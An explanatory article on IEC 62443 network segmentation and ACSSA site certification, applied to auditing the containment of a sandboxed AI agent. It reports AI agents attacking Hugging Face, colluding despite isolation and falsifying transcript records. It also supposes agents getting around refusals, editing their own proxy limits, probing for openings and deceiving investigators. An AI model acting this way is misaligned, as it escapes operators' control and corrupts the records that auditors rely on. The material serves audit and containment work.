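IEC 62443-3-2 sets out how an owner decides where to divide a network. For example, a water company might have a treatment works where the office computers, pump controls, chlorine dosing equipment and automatic shutdown system share one network.

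1. **Define the system.** The company decides which equipment the assessment covers and identifies where it connects to anything else.
2. **Assess the initial risk.** It estimates how bad an attack could be, for instance if someone changed the chlorine dose.
3. **Partition the system.** The office computers must go in a different zone from the control equipment, and the shutdown system must also be separate. The standard recommends separating wireless devices, devices that connect over outside networks, and devices that connect only temporarily, such as a contractor's laptop, but it doesn't require this.
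4. **Assess each zone and conduit.** The conduit that carries pump readings to the office needs its own assessment, because an intruder in the office could try to send commands the other way.
5. **Set target security levels.** Each zone and conduit gets one.
6. **Document the requirements.** For every zone and conduit, the company records the boundary, the access points, the data that flows through each of them, the assets inside, the target level, and any assumptions or outside dependencies.
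7. **Obtain the owner's approval.** The managers accountable for the works review the assessment and accept it.

The standard lets each company choose how to score risks and how to turn a score into a target level, but the company has to write its methods down. Two companies with identical plants could therefore both follow the standard correctly and set different targets.

### Security levels

The levels run from 1 to 4, according to the attacker that a zone should resist.

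| Level | Attacker | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who breaks a rule casually or by accident | None in particular | None in particular | None |
| 2 | Someone who attacks deliberately by simple means | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Someone who uses sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Someone who uses sophisticated means | Extensive | Specific to control systems | High |

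IEC 62443 uses this scale in three ways:

- The **target level** is the one the owner wants for a zone or conduit.
- The **capability level** is the one a product can provide if someone installs and configures it properly.
- The **achieved level** is the one a zone or conduit actually has once it is in operation.

Suppose the water company sets a target of Level 2 for the dosing equipment and buys a firewall with a capability of Level 3. If the installer leaves in a rule that allows all traffic, the zone doesn't achieve Level 2, even though the firewall works correctly and its certificate is valid.

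An owner can also set separate targets for the seven groups of requirements in the standard, one of which concerns restricted data flow. If a zone's targets are T₁ to T₇ and its achieved levels are A₁ to A₇, it meets its targets only if

Aᵢ ≥ Tᵢ for every i from 1 to 7

A high level in one group can't make up for a low level in another, so strict password rules don't compensate for a weak boundary.

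### What a boundary must do at each level

IEC 62443-3-3 lists technical requirements for control systems. Its requirements on restricted data flow get stricter as the security level rises, and each row of the table adds requirements to those in the rows above it.

| Level | Segmentation | Boundary protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logically separate control networks from other networks, and critical control networks from other control networks | Monitor and control traffic at zone boundaries |
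| 2 | Separate these networks physically too | Deny all traffic unless a rule allows it |
| 3 | Run the control network's own services without a connection to other networks | Cut off all traffic on demand ("island mode"), and block all traffic if the boundary protection fails ("fail close") |
| 4 | Isolate critical control networks from the rest both logically and physically | Nothing further |

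Logical separation can rely on the settings of shared equipment, so a wrong setting in a switch could join the networks. Physical separation avoids this risk by giving each network its own equipment.

The group's two other requirements both start at Level 1. The first is that the system must be able to block ordinary messages between people, such as email, from outside the control system. From Level 3, it must be able to block them in both directions. The second is that the system must support separating data, applications and services by how critical they are.

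Failing closed is usually safe for an office network, but at a treatment works it could leave the operators unable to monitor the pumps. IEC 62443-3-3 therefore requires essential functions to continue when a boundary fails closed or goes into island mode. If the only screen that shows the chlorine dose is in the office zone, the works can't both fail closed and keep its essential functions running. The company would have to put another screen inside the control zone.

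### Certificates for products and certificates for sites

The ISA Security Compliance Institute is an industry consortium that runs a family of certification schemes under the name ISASecure. They cover different parts of the standard:

| Scheme | What the evaluator examines | Parts of IEC 62443 |
|---|---|---|
| SDLA | A supplier's process for developing products | 4-1 |
| CSA | A component, such as a controller or firewall, as sold | 4-2, with 4-1 |
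| SSA | A whole control system, as sold | 3-3, with 4-1 |
| ACSSA | A control system in place at a site, with the owner's policies and procedures | 2-1, 2-4, 3-2 and 3-3 |

The first three are evidence of capability. For example, Valmet, a Finnish supplier of control systems, holds a system certificate at Level 1, which requires a system to be able to control traffic at zone boundaries but not to be able to deny it by default. Even a certificate at a higher level would not show that a particular paper mill had switched on denial by default.

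A zone can also fail even if all its parts are certified. According to the ISA Security Compliance Institute's *ISASecure inspection and certification schemes* (2026), two components may meet the same requirement in incompatible ways, so that the zone can't use both features together. A zone can conform even if some of its devices would fail on their own. For example, old controllers that can't store enough log entries can send them to another device in the zone.

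### How an evaluator assesses a site

ACSSA version 1.0.0 took effect on 17 February 2026, according to ISASecure's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA) Certification* (2026). Part 2-1 of the standard covers the owner's security programme, part 2-4 covers the firms that install or maintain the system, part 3-2 covers the zone plan, and part 3-3 covers the technical controls.

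The site must be operating or ready to operate. The owner must be fully accountable for all the hardware and software in its zones, and for every point where traffic enters, leaves or crosses between zones. This is difficult for a site that uses cloud services, because another company runs the servers. The owner can leave such services out of the certified system, and the evaluator then checks that the risk assessment considered threats from the connection to them. But a site isn't eligible if a cloud service can directly or indirectly change the equipment under control. The consortium intends to cover cloud services in later versions.

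The evaluation has three phases, starting with the risk assessment. According to ISASecure's *ACSSA First Stop*, the first requirement for any ACSSA evaluation is a risk assessment that conforms to part 3-2. The evaluator then checks that the owner has written the necessary policies and procedures, and finally that people follow them.

The last two phases correspond to maturity levels, which are separate from security levels and measure how reliably an organisation carries out its procedures. At maturity level 1, staff handle things as they come up, often with no written procedure. Level 2 requires written procedures, level 3 requires evidence that staff consistently follow them, and level 4 requires measurements that show improvement. A written procedure for deleting the accounts of people who leave, for example, would satisfy level 2. Certification requires level 3, so the owner would also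 need records showing that staff had deleted such accounts on the system under evaluation.

The same rule applies to outside contractors. If a maintenance firm has a suitable certificate under part 2-4, the evaluator can accept it as evidence of a documented process. The owner still needs evidence that the firm did the work at this site, since it may have earned its certificate with work elsewhere.

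Part 2-1 doesn't always require a policy for using the technical functions in part 3-3. ACSSA adds a few requirements to fill these gaps, so the evaluator can judge whether the owner uses each function appropriately.

The evaluator reads configuration files, network diagrams, risk assessments and contracts, and interviews administrators, operators, maintenance staff and suppliers. They also inspect physical separation, network configuration and system settings. They can collect evidence through a document portal, a questionnaire or a shared screen as well as a visit, and have to record where each item came from and how they saw it.

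**Technical tests** have a smaller role. ACSSA lists them as one type of evidence, alongside documents and observation, but the evaluator doesn't run the independent tests that the product schemes require. Those tests cover selected security functions and include aggressive scanning for vulnerabilities. The evaluator could presumably review the results of the owner's tests. Any scan or test that might affect the site needs a risk justification and the owner's approval.

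This caution makes sense when a scan could stop a pump, but it weakens the evidence that the boundaries hold. An evaluator can read a firewall's rules, see that they deny traffic by default, and still miss an unlisted cable that bypasses it. The payment-card rules, by contrast, require someone to try to cross the boundary.

Sampling can also miss faults. At a large site, the evaluator may examine only a representative selection of systems and zones. Suppose the evaluator examines eight of a site's 40 zones at random, and one of the 40 has a faulty firewall rule. The chance of examining the faulty zone is 20%. If three zones have faulty rules, the chance of examining at least one is about 50%. Choosing the riskiest zones instead improves the odds if faults tend to occur there.

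### What counts as a pass

The evaluator gives each requirement a result. Apart from "met" and "not met", there are several reasons why a requirement may not count against the owner:

- It belongs to a higher security level than the zone's target.
- It concerns a technology that the zone doesn't use.
- The owner has documented a risk-based reason for not meeting it.
- It isn't feasible, or the law forbids it.
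- The owner has a documented compensating measure in place.

A compensating measure replaces a specified one that isn't available. For example, if an old controller can't give each user a separate account, the owner might lock the room and record who enters.

A site passes if no applicable requirement has the result "not met". Some flexibility is unavoidable with old equipment, but it means two certified sites may have met quite different sets of requirements. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell how many exceptions the evaluator accepted. The full report is more useful for that, but the owner decides who outside the evaluation can read it.

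A certificate is valid for three years. In the first and second years, the certification body returns to review the basic requirements, a sample of the other requirements, and any changes to the system. It chooses part of the sample according to risk and part at random. Faults can be major or minor, which determines how the owner has to deal with them. The site needs a full recertification in the third year, and the owner doesn't have to meet any new requirements in the scheme until then.

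Owners can also choose an inspection, which uses the same methods but produces a report without an overall verdict. The report describes the site at the time of the inspection, and there are no later visits. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Instructions and policies for use of ISASecure symbols and certificates* (2026) prohibits owners from advertising that a site "passed ACSSA inspection", even if the site met every requirement.

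An inspection report can later count towards certification. The certification body first has to find out what has changed and check that staff have kept following the procedures for ten high-risk requirements. If the report is more than a year old, the body also has to do everything an annual review involves.

### Who checks the certifiers

ACSSA requires certification bodies to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. To accredit a certification body, another organisation examines whether it is competent, impartial and consistent. The accrediting organisation must belong to an international arrangement whose members recognise each other's work.

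The ISA Security Compliance Institute writes the scheme's rules and hears appeals about how certification bodies apply them, but it doesn't grant or revoke certificates for sites. It can let a certification body start work before formal accreditation if an assessor has found that the body meets the requirements. The body then has 18 months to obtain accreditation, and the certificates it issues in that period are valid under the scheme.

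The rules also require most individual evaluators to have at least four years of experience installing, running or maintaining control systems, though a higher degree in cybersecurity reduces this. Evaluators must know IEC 62443 and attend training on the scheme every year. A lead evaluator must have at least three years of experience as an external auditor of organisations' cybersecurity.

Perseus Information Security Consulting, which has offices in the United States and Turkey, is the first accredited ACSSA certification body. A2LA accredited the company, according to the trade blog article *Fully accredited cyber certification for security consultant* (2026). ISASecure announced the accreditation on 9 June 2026.

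It is unclear whether any site has been certified yet. ISASecure's website lists certified components, systems and development organisations, but not certified sites. Some sites could still have certificates, because owners can keep them private. The first certification body was accredited only in June, so there are probably few certified sites, if any.

### Tests on board ships

Ship classification has a procedure in which the inspector watches the boundary tests. Classification societies set technical rules for ships and send surveyors to check that each ship meets them. Their international association has a set of rules on cyber resilience, Unified Requirement E26, for ships whose construction contracts date from 1 July 2024 or later. (The association's initials, IACS, are also the usual abbreviation for "industrial automation and control systems".)

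E26 requires the ship's systems to be grouped into security zones, and only explicitly allowed traffic may cross a zone's boundary. Navigation equipment, for example, must be in a different zone from the engine controls. Before delivery, the company that integrated the systems has to show a surveyor that the zones match the approved plans. It must use a test procedure that the classification society has approved.

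E26 provides more direct evidence of segmentation than ACSSA, because a surveyor sees an attempted connection from the crew's network to the engine controls fail, which a diagram can't show. The tests are also easier to arrange on a ship that hasn't entered service than at a waterworks, which has to keep supplying water.

But the surveyor sees only the attempts in the test procedure, so the result has the same limits as any other boundary test. It also covers only the ship as delivered. Later annual surveys rely mainly on the shipowner's records, much like ACSSA's reviews.

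### Objections to certification

**The owner chooses the scope.** A company with five plants could submit only its best plant for certification, or only the best-kept part of one. ACSSA limits this by holding the owner accountable for every entry and exit point and requiring the risk assessment to cover connections to anything left out. The owner may not use the certificate to imply that the whole company, or a system outside the certified scope, has passed.

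These rules address false claims but still allow true ones that mislead. A company may advertise that it "has several key facilities certified", and a casual reader could assume these include the plant that supplies them. The owner also sets the target levels, and a lower target removes requirements. The evaluator checks how the owner chose the target but does not apply a common scale. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore ask to see the list of zones and their targets.

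**The owner pays for the assessment.** A certification body that fails many applicants may lose business to a more lenient competitor. The scheme's rules mostly address other financial ties:

- A certification body may not sell significant consulting or other services to an owner whose site it certifies.
- Someone who has given advice on a control system must wait two years before taking part in a certification decision about it.
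- A certification body and its client may not be major owners of each other, and neither may provide significant financing to the other.
- If the certification body buys something from its client, the price may not depend on the assessment.

The rule about consulting matters in practice because Perseus also advises companies on industrial control systems. Perseus helped develop ACSSA as a member of the consortium.

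None of this removes the basic incentive, because the owner still pays the certification fee. Accreditation provides some protection, since the accrediting organisation keeps monitoring the certification body and could withdraw its approval. When a site fails, the certification body normally gives the owner a report but doesn't notify the scheme's central directory, so the public can't calculate what proportion of applicants pass or compare certification bodies. The detailed criteria are also available only to consortium members and people who buy them.

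The site can change after the evaluator leaves. An administrator could open a path through the firewall a day later. The next review is up to a year away, and its sample might not include that firewall.

ACSSA certifies the owner's practices as well as the settings. The owner must keep the equipment list and the security programme under change control, which means staff record and approve every change. Maturity level 3 requires evidence that staff follow their procedures. If they do, someone should notice a new network path long before the next review.

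This approach is reasonable for equipment that changes slowly and is changed by only a few trained people. But it is indirect, because good habits make an unauthorised path less likely without showing that none exists today. In its third year, a certificate's reliability depends heavily on those habits, especially for zones that no evaluator has examined.

### Whether certification reduces intrusions

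Meeting the standard doesn't necessarily make a site less likely to suffer an intrusion. ACSSA can't yet provide evidence on whether it does, because the scheme is less than a year old and its certificates last three years.

A simple comparison of recorded intrusions at certified and uncertified sites would be hard to interpret. Owners who apply for certification probably have better security to begin with, so their sites might suffer fewer intrusions even if certification had no effect. But IEC 62443 requires owners to log and analyse security events, so certified sites may notice intrusions that others miss, and could record more of them even if fewer occurred.

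Testing whether certification reduces intrusions would also require many sites. Suppose 5% of uncertified sites have a serious intrusion each year and certification halves this to 2.5%. A study would need to follow about 900 sites in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It could follow fewer sites for longer if the two groups stayed comparable.

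Segmentation may be easier to study than certification, because far more sites have it. Researchers could compare how much of the network intruders reached at divided and undivided sites. This would measure how well segmentation limits the damage once someone is inside, which is its purpose. The comparison would depend on investigators being able to reconstruct the intruder's route.

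## What an auditor of an agent deployment can examine and state

An auditor could assess the report-writing agent much as a certification body assesses a waterworks under IEC 62443. The standard is about equipment such as pumps and valves, but its method applies to any system that has assets, connections between them and someone responsible for both.

### Zones and conduits for the example deployment

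Five zones seem sensible:

- The agent zone holds the sandbox and the files under `/reports`.
- The package zone holds the mirror.
- The mail zone holds the mail service.
- The staff data zone holds the staff database.
- The control zone holds the tool-call checker, the proxy, the credentials, the logs, and the software that passes text between the model and the sandbox.

The control zone has to be separate because an agent that could edit the proxy's rules could remove its own network limits. A waterworks keeps its automatic shutdown system apart from the pump controls for the same reason.

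| Conduit | Traffic the operator intends | What the auditor has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent zone to mirror | Requests for packages | Whether a request can make the mirror contact another host |
| Agent zone to mail service | Messages to Dana | Which component applies the limit on recipients |
| Mirror to internet | Downloads of new packages | Who can trigger a download |
| Mail service to staff database | Lookups of staff records | Whose permissions the service uses for a lookup |
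| Control zone to model | Tasks and the text of reports | Whether another company hosts the model |
| Administrators to control zone | Changes to rules and credentials | Which accounts can make changes, and who approves them |

The agent's permissions list only the conduits to the mirror and the mail service. The mirror's link to the internet and the mail service's link to the database raised the agent's transitive reach from two destinations to four. IEC 62443-3-2 would require the operator to document both links, because the record for each zone has to include its access points and outside dependencies. The diagram also gives an auditor a reason to ask who hosts the model, which the permissions don't. If another company hosts it, the text of every report the model reads leaves the operator's network.

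### Choosing an attacker level

The operator has to set a target security level for each zone and conduit, but the levels are based on an attacker's resources, skills and motivation, which don't apply neatly to an agent. An agent that deletes a backup while tidying a folder resembles the careless employee of Level 1. One that deliberately uses an ordinary command to get around a refusal is closer to Level 2. A prompt injection combines the motivation of the stranger who planted the text with the skill of the model.

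Level 3 is probably the right target for a boundary around an agent that has a shell and runs on a leading model. It assumes an attacker with sophisticated means and specialist skills, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had both. A weaker model might justify Level 2. But unlike in a factory, the attacker's skill here depends on a component the operator installs, so the operator would have to reconsider the level at every model upgrade, even if the network hadn't changed.

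Several of the Level 3 requirements for restricted data flow apply well to an agent's sandbox. "Island mode" becomes a switch that cuts the sandbox off from everything outside it. Failing closed is easier than at a waterworks, because a late report puts nobody in danger. The requirement that a control network run its own services without a connection to other networks becomes a requirement for a mirror that serves only stored copies. Physical separation, which is required from Level 2, is harder in a cloud data centre where customers share machines. An auditor might accept a small virtual machine as a compensating measure.

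### Evidence to ask for

For the conduit to the mail service, an auditor would want at least:

1. the approved policy, with its date and the name of the person who approved it
2. the scope of the mail token, exported from the running service and not copied from a design document
3. a solver's comparison of that scope with the policy
4. the results of a boundary test, with the full list of attempts
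5. the mail service's own log of messages sent with the token
6. records of changes to the token, the proxy's rules and the mail service's software
7. a list of the accounts that can make such changes.

ACSSA evaluators rely mainly on documents and observation because a scan could stop a pump. An operator can copy a sandbox and test the copy without using real data, so an auditor of agents has much less reason to skip testing.

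Some of this evidence may belong to other companies. ACSSA requires the owner of a site to be fully accountable for everything in its zones, but many operators of agents could not meet that condition. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes responsibility for agents' risks as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and concludes that none of them can ensure an agent's security alone. An auditor may therefore have to rely on someone else's audit of the cloud platform, after checking that it covered the features the operator uses.

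The same report sets out ten principles for managing these risks, including least privilege, auditability and validated deployment. It finds that the practices behind them vary considerably in maturity, and that work on multi-agent systems and supply chains is still at the research stage. Auditors of agents have no requirements to check against that are as settled as those in IEC 62443-3-3.

### Where the industrial model stops fitting

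The model works well for the parts of a deployment that change slowly and that the operator controls. Its distinction between capability and achieved levels is particularly useful. A well-built sandbox product has a high capability level, but the deployment's achieved level is low if someone has left a general mail token in the sandbox.

It works less well for the agent zone. A pump controller runs the program that an engineer loaded, so an evaluator can compare that program with the approved version. But the agent's sandbox may run a script written only hours earlier, so an inventory of its software goes out of date almost at once. The auditor should therefore assume that the zone can run anything and focus on examining its conduits.

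Those conduits also carry a different kind of traffic, because a message to Dana can contain any text. Pump readings have a fixed format, and a firewall can pass them while blocking commands. The fixed format also limits how quickly information can leave. A 1,000-character message holds about 6,000 bits if each character is one of 64, and a pump sending one 16-bit reading per second would need more than six minutes to send as much.

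An operator can make an agent's conduit more like an industrial one. For example, the mail service could accept only a stored report's number and always send that report to Dana. The agent could not name another recipient, though the report could still contain anything the agent wrote in it.

Change control is another weak point because it depends on the owner approving changes, and the supplier of a hosted tool can change what the tool does without telling anyone. The operator can either run a fixed version locally or place the tool outside its own zones and assume that the supplier may do anything with the data it receives.

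The biggest difference is that the party inside the zone may search for openings. Industrial segmentation partly allows for this, since it is meant to slow an intruder who has already taken over a machine. With an agent, the auditor should assume from the first day that an intruder is in the zone. Sampling is then much less useful, because an agent that tries every conduit can find a faulty rule that the sample missed. The example deployment has only six conduits, so an auditor can examine all of them.

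### Dates, periods and degrees of assurance

Auditors of other systems already distinguish between a statement about a date and one about a period. For example, under SOC 2, a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, an accountant reports on a service company's controls over security and related matters. A Type 1 report covers whether suitably designed controls were in place on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period, often six to twelve months.

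A Type 2 report gives more evidence, but much of it comes from samples. Suppose an operator made 400 changes to tokens and network rules during the year, and the auditor finds a proper approval for each of 25 chosen at random. Even if 43 of the 400 changes lacked approval, the sample would have a 5% chance of missing them all. That risk may be tolerable for a control whose occasional failure does little harm, but a single unapproved rule could let an agent act outside its permissions.

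ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information, distinguishes between reasonable and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states that, in their opinion, the settings implement the policy in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest otherwise.

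Neither is a guarantee. The operator and auditor should agree in advance which gaps in a boundary count as material. They might decide, for instance, that any route to an unapproved recipient does. A financial auditor can ignore an error too small to affect a reader's decisions, but a small gap in a boundary may let through as much as a large one.

### Five statements an auditor might sign

Let X be "the agent sends mail to anyone except Dana". A customer might ask for any of five statements about it.

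| Statement | Evidence and access needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The policy forbids X | The approved policy, in the version in force | The wording has the meaning its author intended |
| The settings in force on a date implement the policy | Settings and credential scopes, exported from every enforcement point | The software applies its settings as documented |
| No forbidden action was performed in a period | Logs from every system where an effect could occur | The logs are complete and unaltered |
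| No forbidden action is reachable | The settings, a complete map of conduits, and knowledge of what each service can do | No path is missing from the map, and the trusted base works correctly |
| This will remain so | Change procedures, and records that staff followed them | Nobody makes an unchecked change or discovers a new flaw |

An auditor can usually give reasonable assurance that the policy forbids a given action. If the operator wrote the policy in Cedar, a solver can confirm, for example, that it permits no messages to anyone except the approved recipient. A policy written in prose requires more judgement. For example, "Send reports only to the project lead" forbids sending reports to Bob, but it would allow this if Bob became the project lead.

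The auditor can also give reasonable assurance about the settings on a given date, if they can see all of them. This is a Type 1 statement, and it corresponds to the inclusion condition for the enforcement points the auditor lists. The exports should all come from the same moment, because firewall rules read in the morning and a token read in the afternoon may never have been in force together. If the token grants general permission to send mail, the auditor has to report that the settings don't implement the policy.

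Whether an auditor can state that no forbidden action was performed depends on the action. For example, if an agent may email only Dana, the mail service could record every message before sending it and keep a copy of the record where nobody can edit it. An auditor who confirms that this works, and that the agent had no other way to send mail, can read the whole record and give reasonable assurance that every message in September went to Dana.

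Other forbidden actions, such as passing information to an outsider through the timing of package requests, may leave no recognisable record. An auditor can probably offer only limited assurance about forbidden actions in general. A SOC 2 Type 2 report does not provide the missing assurance, because a control can work exactly as designed all year and still permit too much.

**Reachable actions.** For an agent with a shell, no auditor could responsibly sign "no forbidden action is reachable" without conditions. A narrower statement is possible:

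> On 1 October 2026, no sequence of outputs from the agent could cause the mail service to deliver a message to anyone except Dana, provided that:
>
> 1. the attached list of conduits is complete;
> 2. the mail service enforces the recipient limit in the agent's token;
> 3. the agent cannot obtain or use any other credential for sending mail;
> 4. the proxy, the virtual machine software and the processor work as documented.

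The auditor can test whether the mail service enforces the limit, and can search for other credentials in the agent zone and the services it contacts. Nobody can fully test whether the list of conduits is complete or the virtual machine software is free of flaws. Using machine-checked proofs or a simpler agent, such as one that only picks from a short list of fixed actions, can reduce what the reader has to take on trust.

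It is much easier for an auditor to sign a finding that an agent can exceed its permissions than a finding that it cannot. The first needs no conditions, because one forbidden message that arrives in a test mailbox is enough to support it.

An auditor can't certify that any of these findings will remain true. An administrator may change a rule the next day. Even if the deployment doesn't change, someone may discover a flaw in the virtual machine software, which would mean that one of the statement's conditions was already false when the auditor signed it.

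The auditor can instead examine how the operator handles changes. In a Type 2 statement, the auditor might report that, throughout the period, the operator repeated the analysis and the boundary test before each change took effect. This is easier to support if the deployment software blocks any change that fails the analysis. The auditor can also make the statement about reachable actions expire when anyone changes a conduit, a credential or a service. Replacing the model wouldn't invalidate this statement, because it covers any output the model could produce, but a more capable model might justify a higher attacker level.

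### How scope limited the review of OpenAI's agents

The questions, dates and records agreed for an investigation can limit its findings as much as the investigators' skill can. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined what OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment.

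OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July 2026, but virtually all the data the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. A summary that Greenblatt (2026) posted the next day under the same title gives the scope as 7 to 13 July. Virtually all the evidence therefore dates from after 5 July, when OpenAI's staff found agents in control of the package service. The evidence also stops before the compromise of OpenAI's own systems ended.

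The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's planned repairs.

The review found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. But it can't establish what else the agents could have reached, or whether OpenAI's new limits would stop them. Someone who heard only that independent experts had investigated the incident might wrongly assume that they had assessed the containment.

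The investigators' limited access also restricted the review. They could request data but could not inspect OpenAI's infrastructure directly or query the main model involved. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

To check whether the transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the recorded action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they believed the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of that activity. This method can't reveal activity that appears in neither the messages nor the transcripts.

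Agents had falsified some of the records in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

The investigators had too much material to read by hand, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that the agents had deceived them deliberately. Rules on auditors' independence usually cover money and employment. When an auditor uses AI to read the evidence, it would be sensible for those rules to cover the choice of model too.

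According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, which would cover the causes of an agent's behaviour, could take weeks or months, while a narrower one can provide basic facts sooner. This is a good reason for an auditor to start with a narrow scope, as long as readers can see what it excludes.

### What laws and proposals now ask for

Lawmakers have begun to require audits of AI developers, but these audits mostly check whether a company follows its own procedures. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if they train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

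The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, although the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The signed report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assess its internal controls in detail. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from documenting processes to showing that they work as intended, which resembles the step from a Type 1 to a Type 2 report.

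However, the developer writes the safety framework that the auditor checks. The Illinois General Assembly requires that framework to cover risks from a model circumventing oversight during internal use, but only where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An auditor would not have to examine the actions an agent can take unless the developer had promised to limit them. The law does not cover a company that merely runs a report-writing agent.

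The law firm DLA Piper (2026) wrote in July that Illinois had the only AI law in the United States with a third-party audit requirement. A draft federal bill would have the government license organisations to audit large developers, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Licensing would determine who could carry out audits, but whether they covered containment would depend on the accompanying standards.

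From 1 January 2029, a California law described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) will allow only registered auditors to sell or conduct the AI audits it covers. They must avoid conflicts of interest and give each client a signed statement that they conducted the audit according to the law. The statement doesn't have to include any finding about which actions an agent can take.

A second California law, SB 813, creates a voluntary framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Working groups will help identify safety standards, which could include a test of what an agent can reach.

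The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 provides for internal controls and an external auditor, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An audit of those controls would cover an agent's reachable actions only if the controls included an analysis of them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology addressed the subject more directly in January 2026, when it asked for public comment on securing AI agents, including ways to limit and monitor their access to the systems around them. However, a request for comment creates no requirement that an auditor could check.

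*From Intent to Execution Grant*, a conformance profile from September 2026, is much more precise. It specifies how a system should approve one fully described action, such as paying a stated sum to a stated account. Approval produces a grant that can be used once, and only for that action. If the action, the policy or the supporting evidence changes in a way that matters to the decision, the system must refuse or decide again.

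The security company behind the profile tested a small implementation for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant succeeded. A product that passed such tests could enforce the limit of one purchase even when two agents acted at once, if both had to use the same grant. An auditor could sign a statement that the product conformed to the profile. This would establish how one enforcement point behaves, but it would not rule out that an agent could reach the bank another way.

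OpenAI has called for safety cases that cover containment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. It works better than a compliance audit for assessing reachable actions because its writers must state the assumptions it depends on, as in the conditional statement about Dana's mail. The company that writes the case may not know about every conduit, so an auditor would need access to the running system as well as the document.
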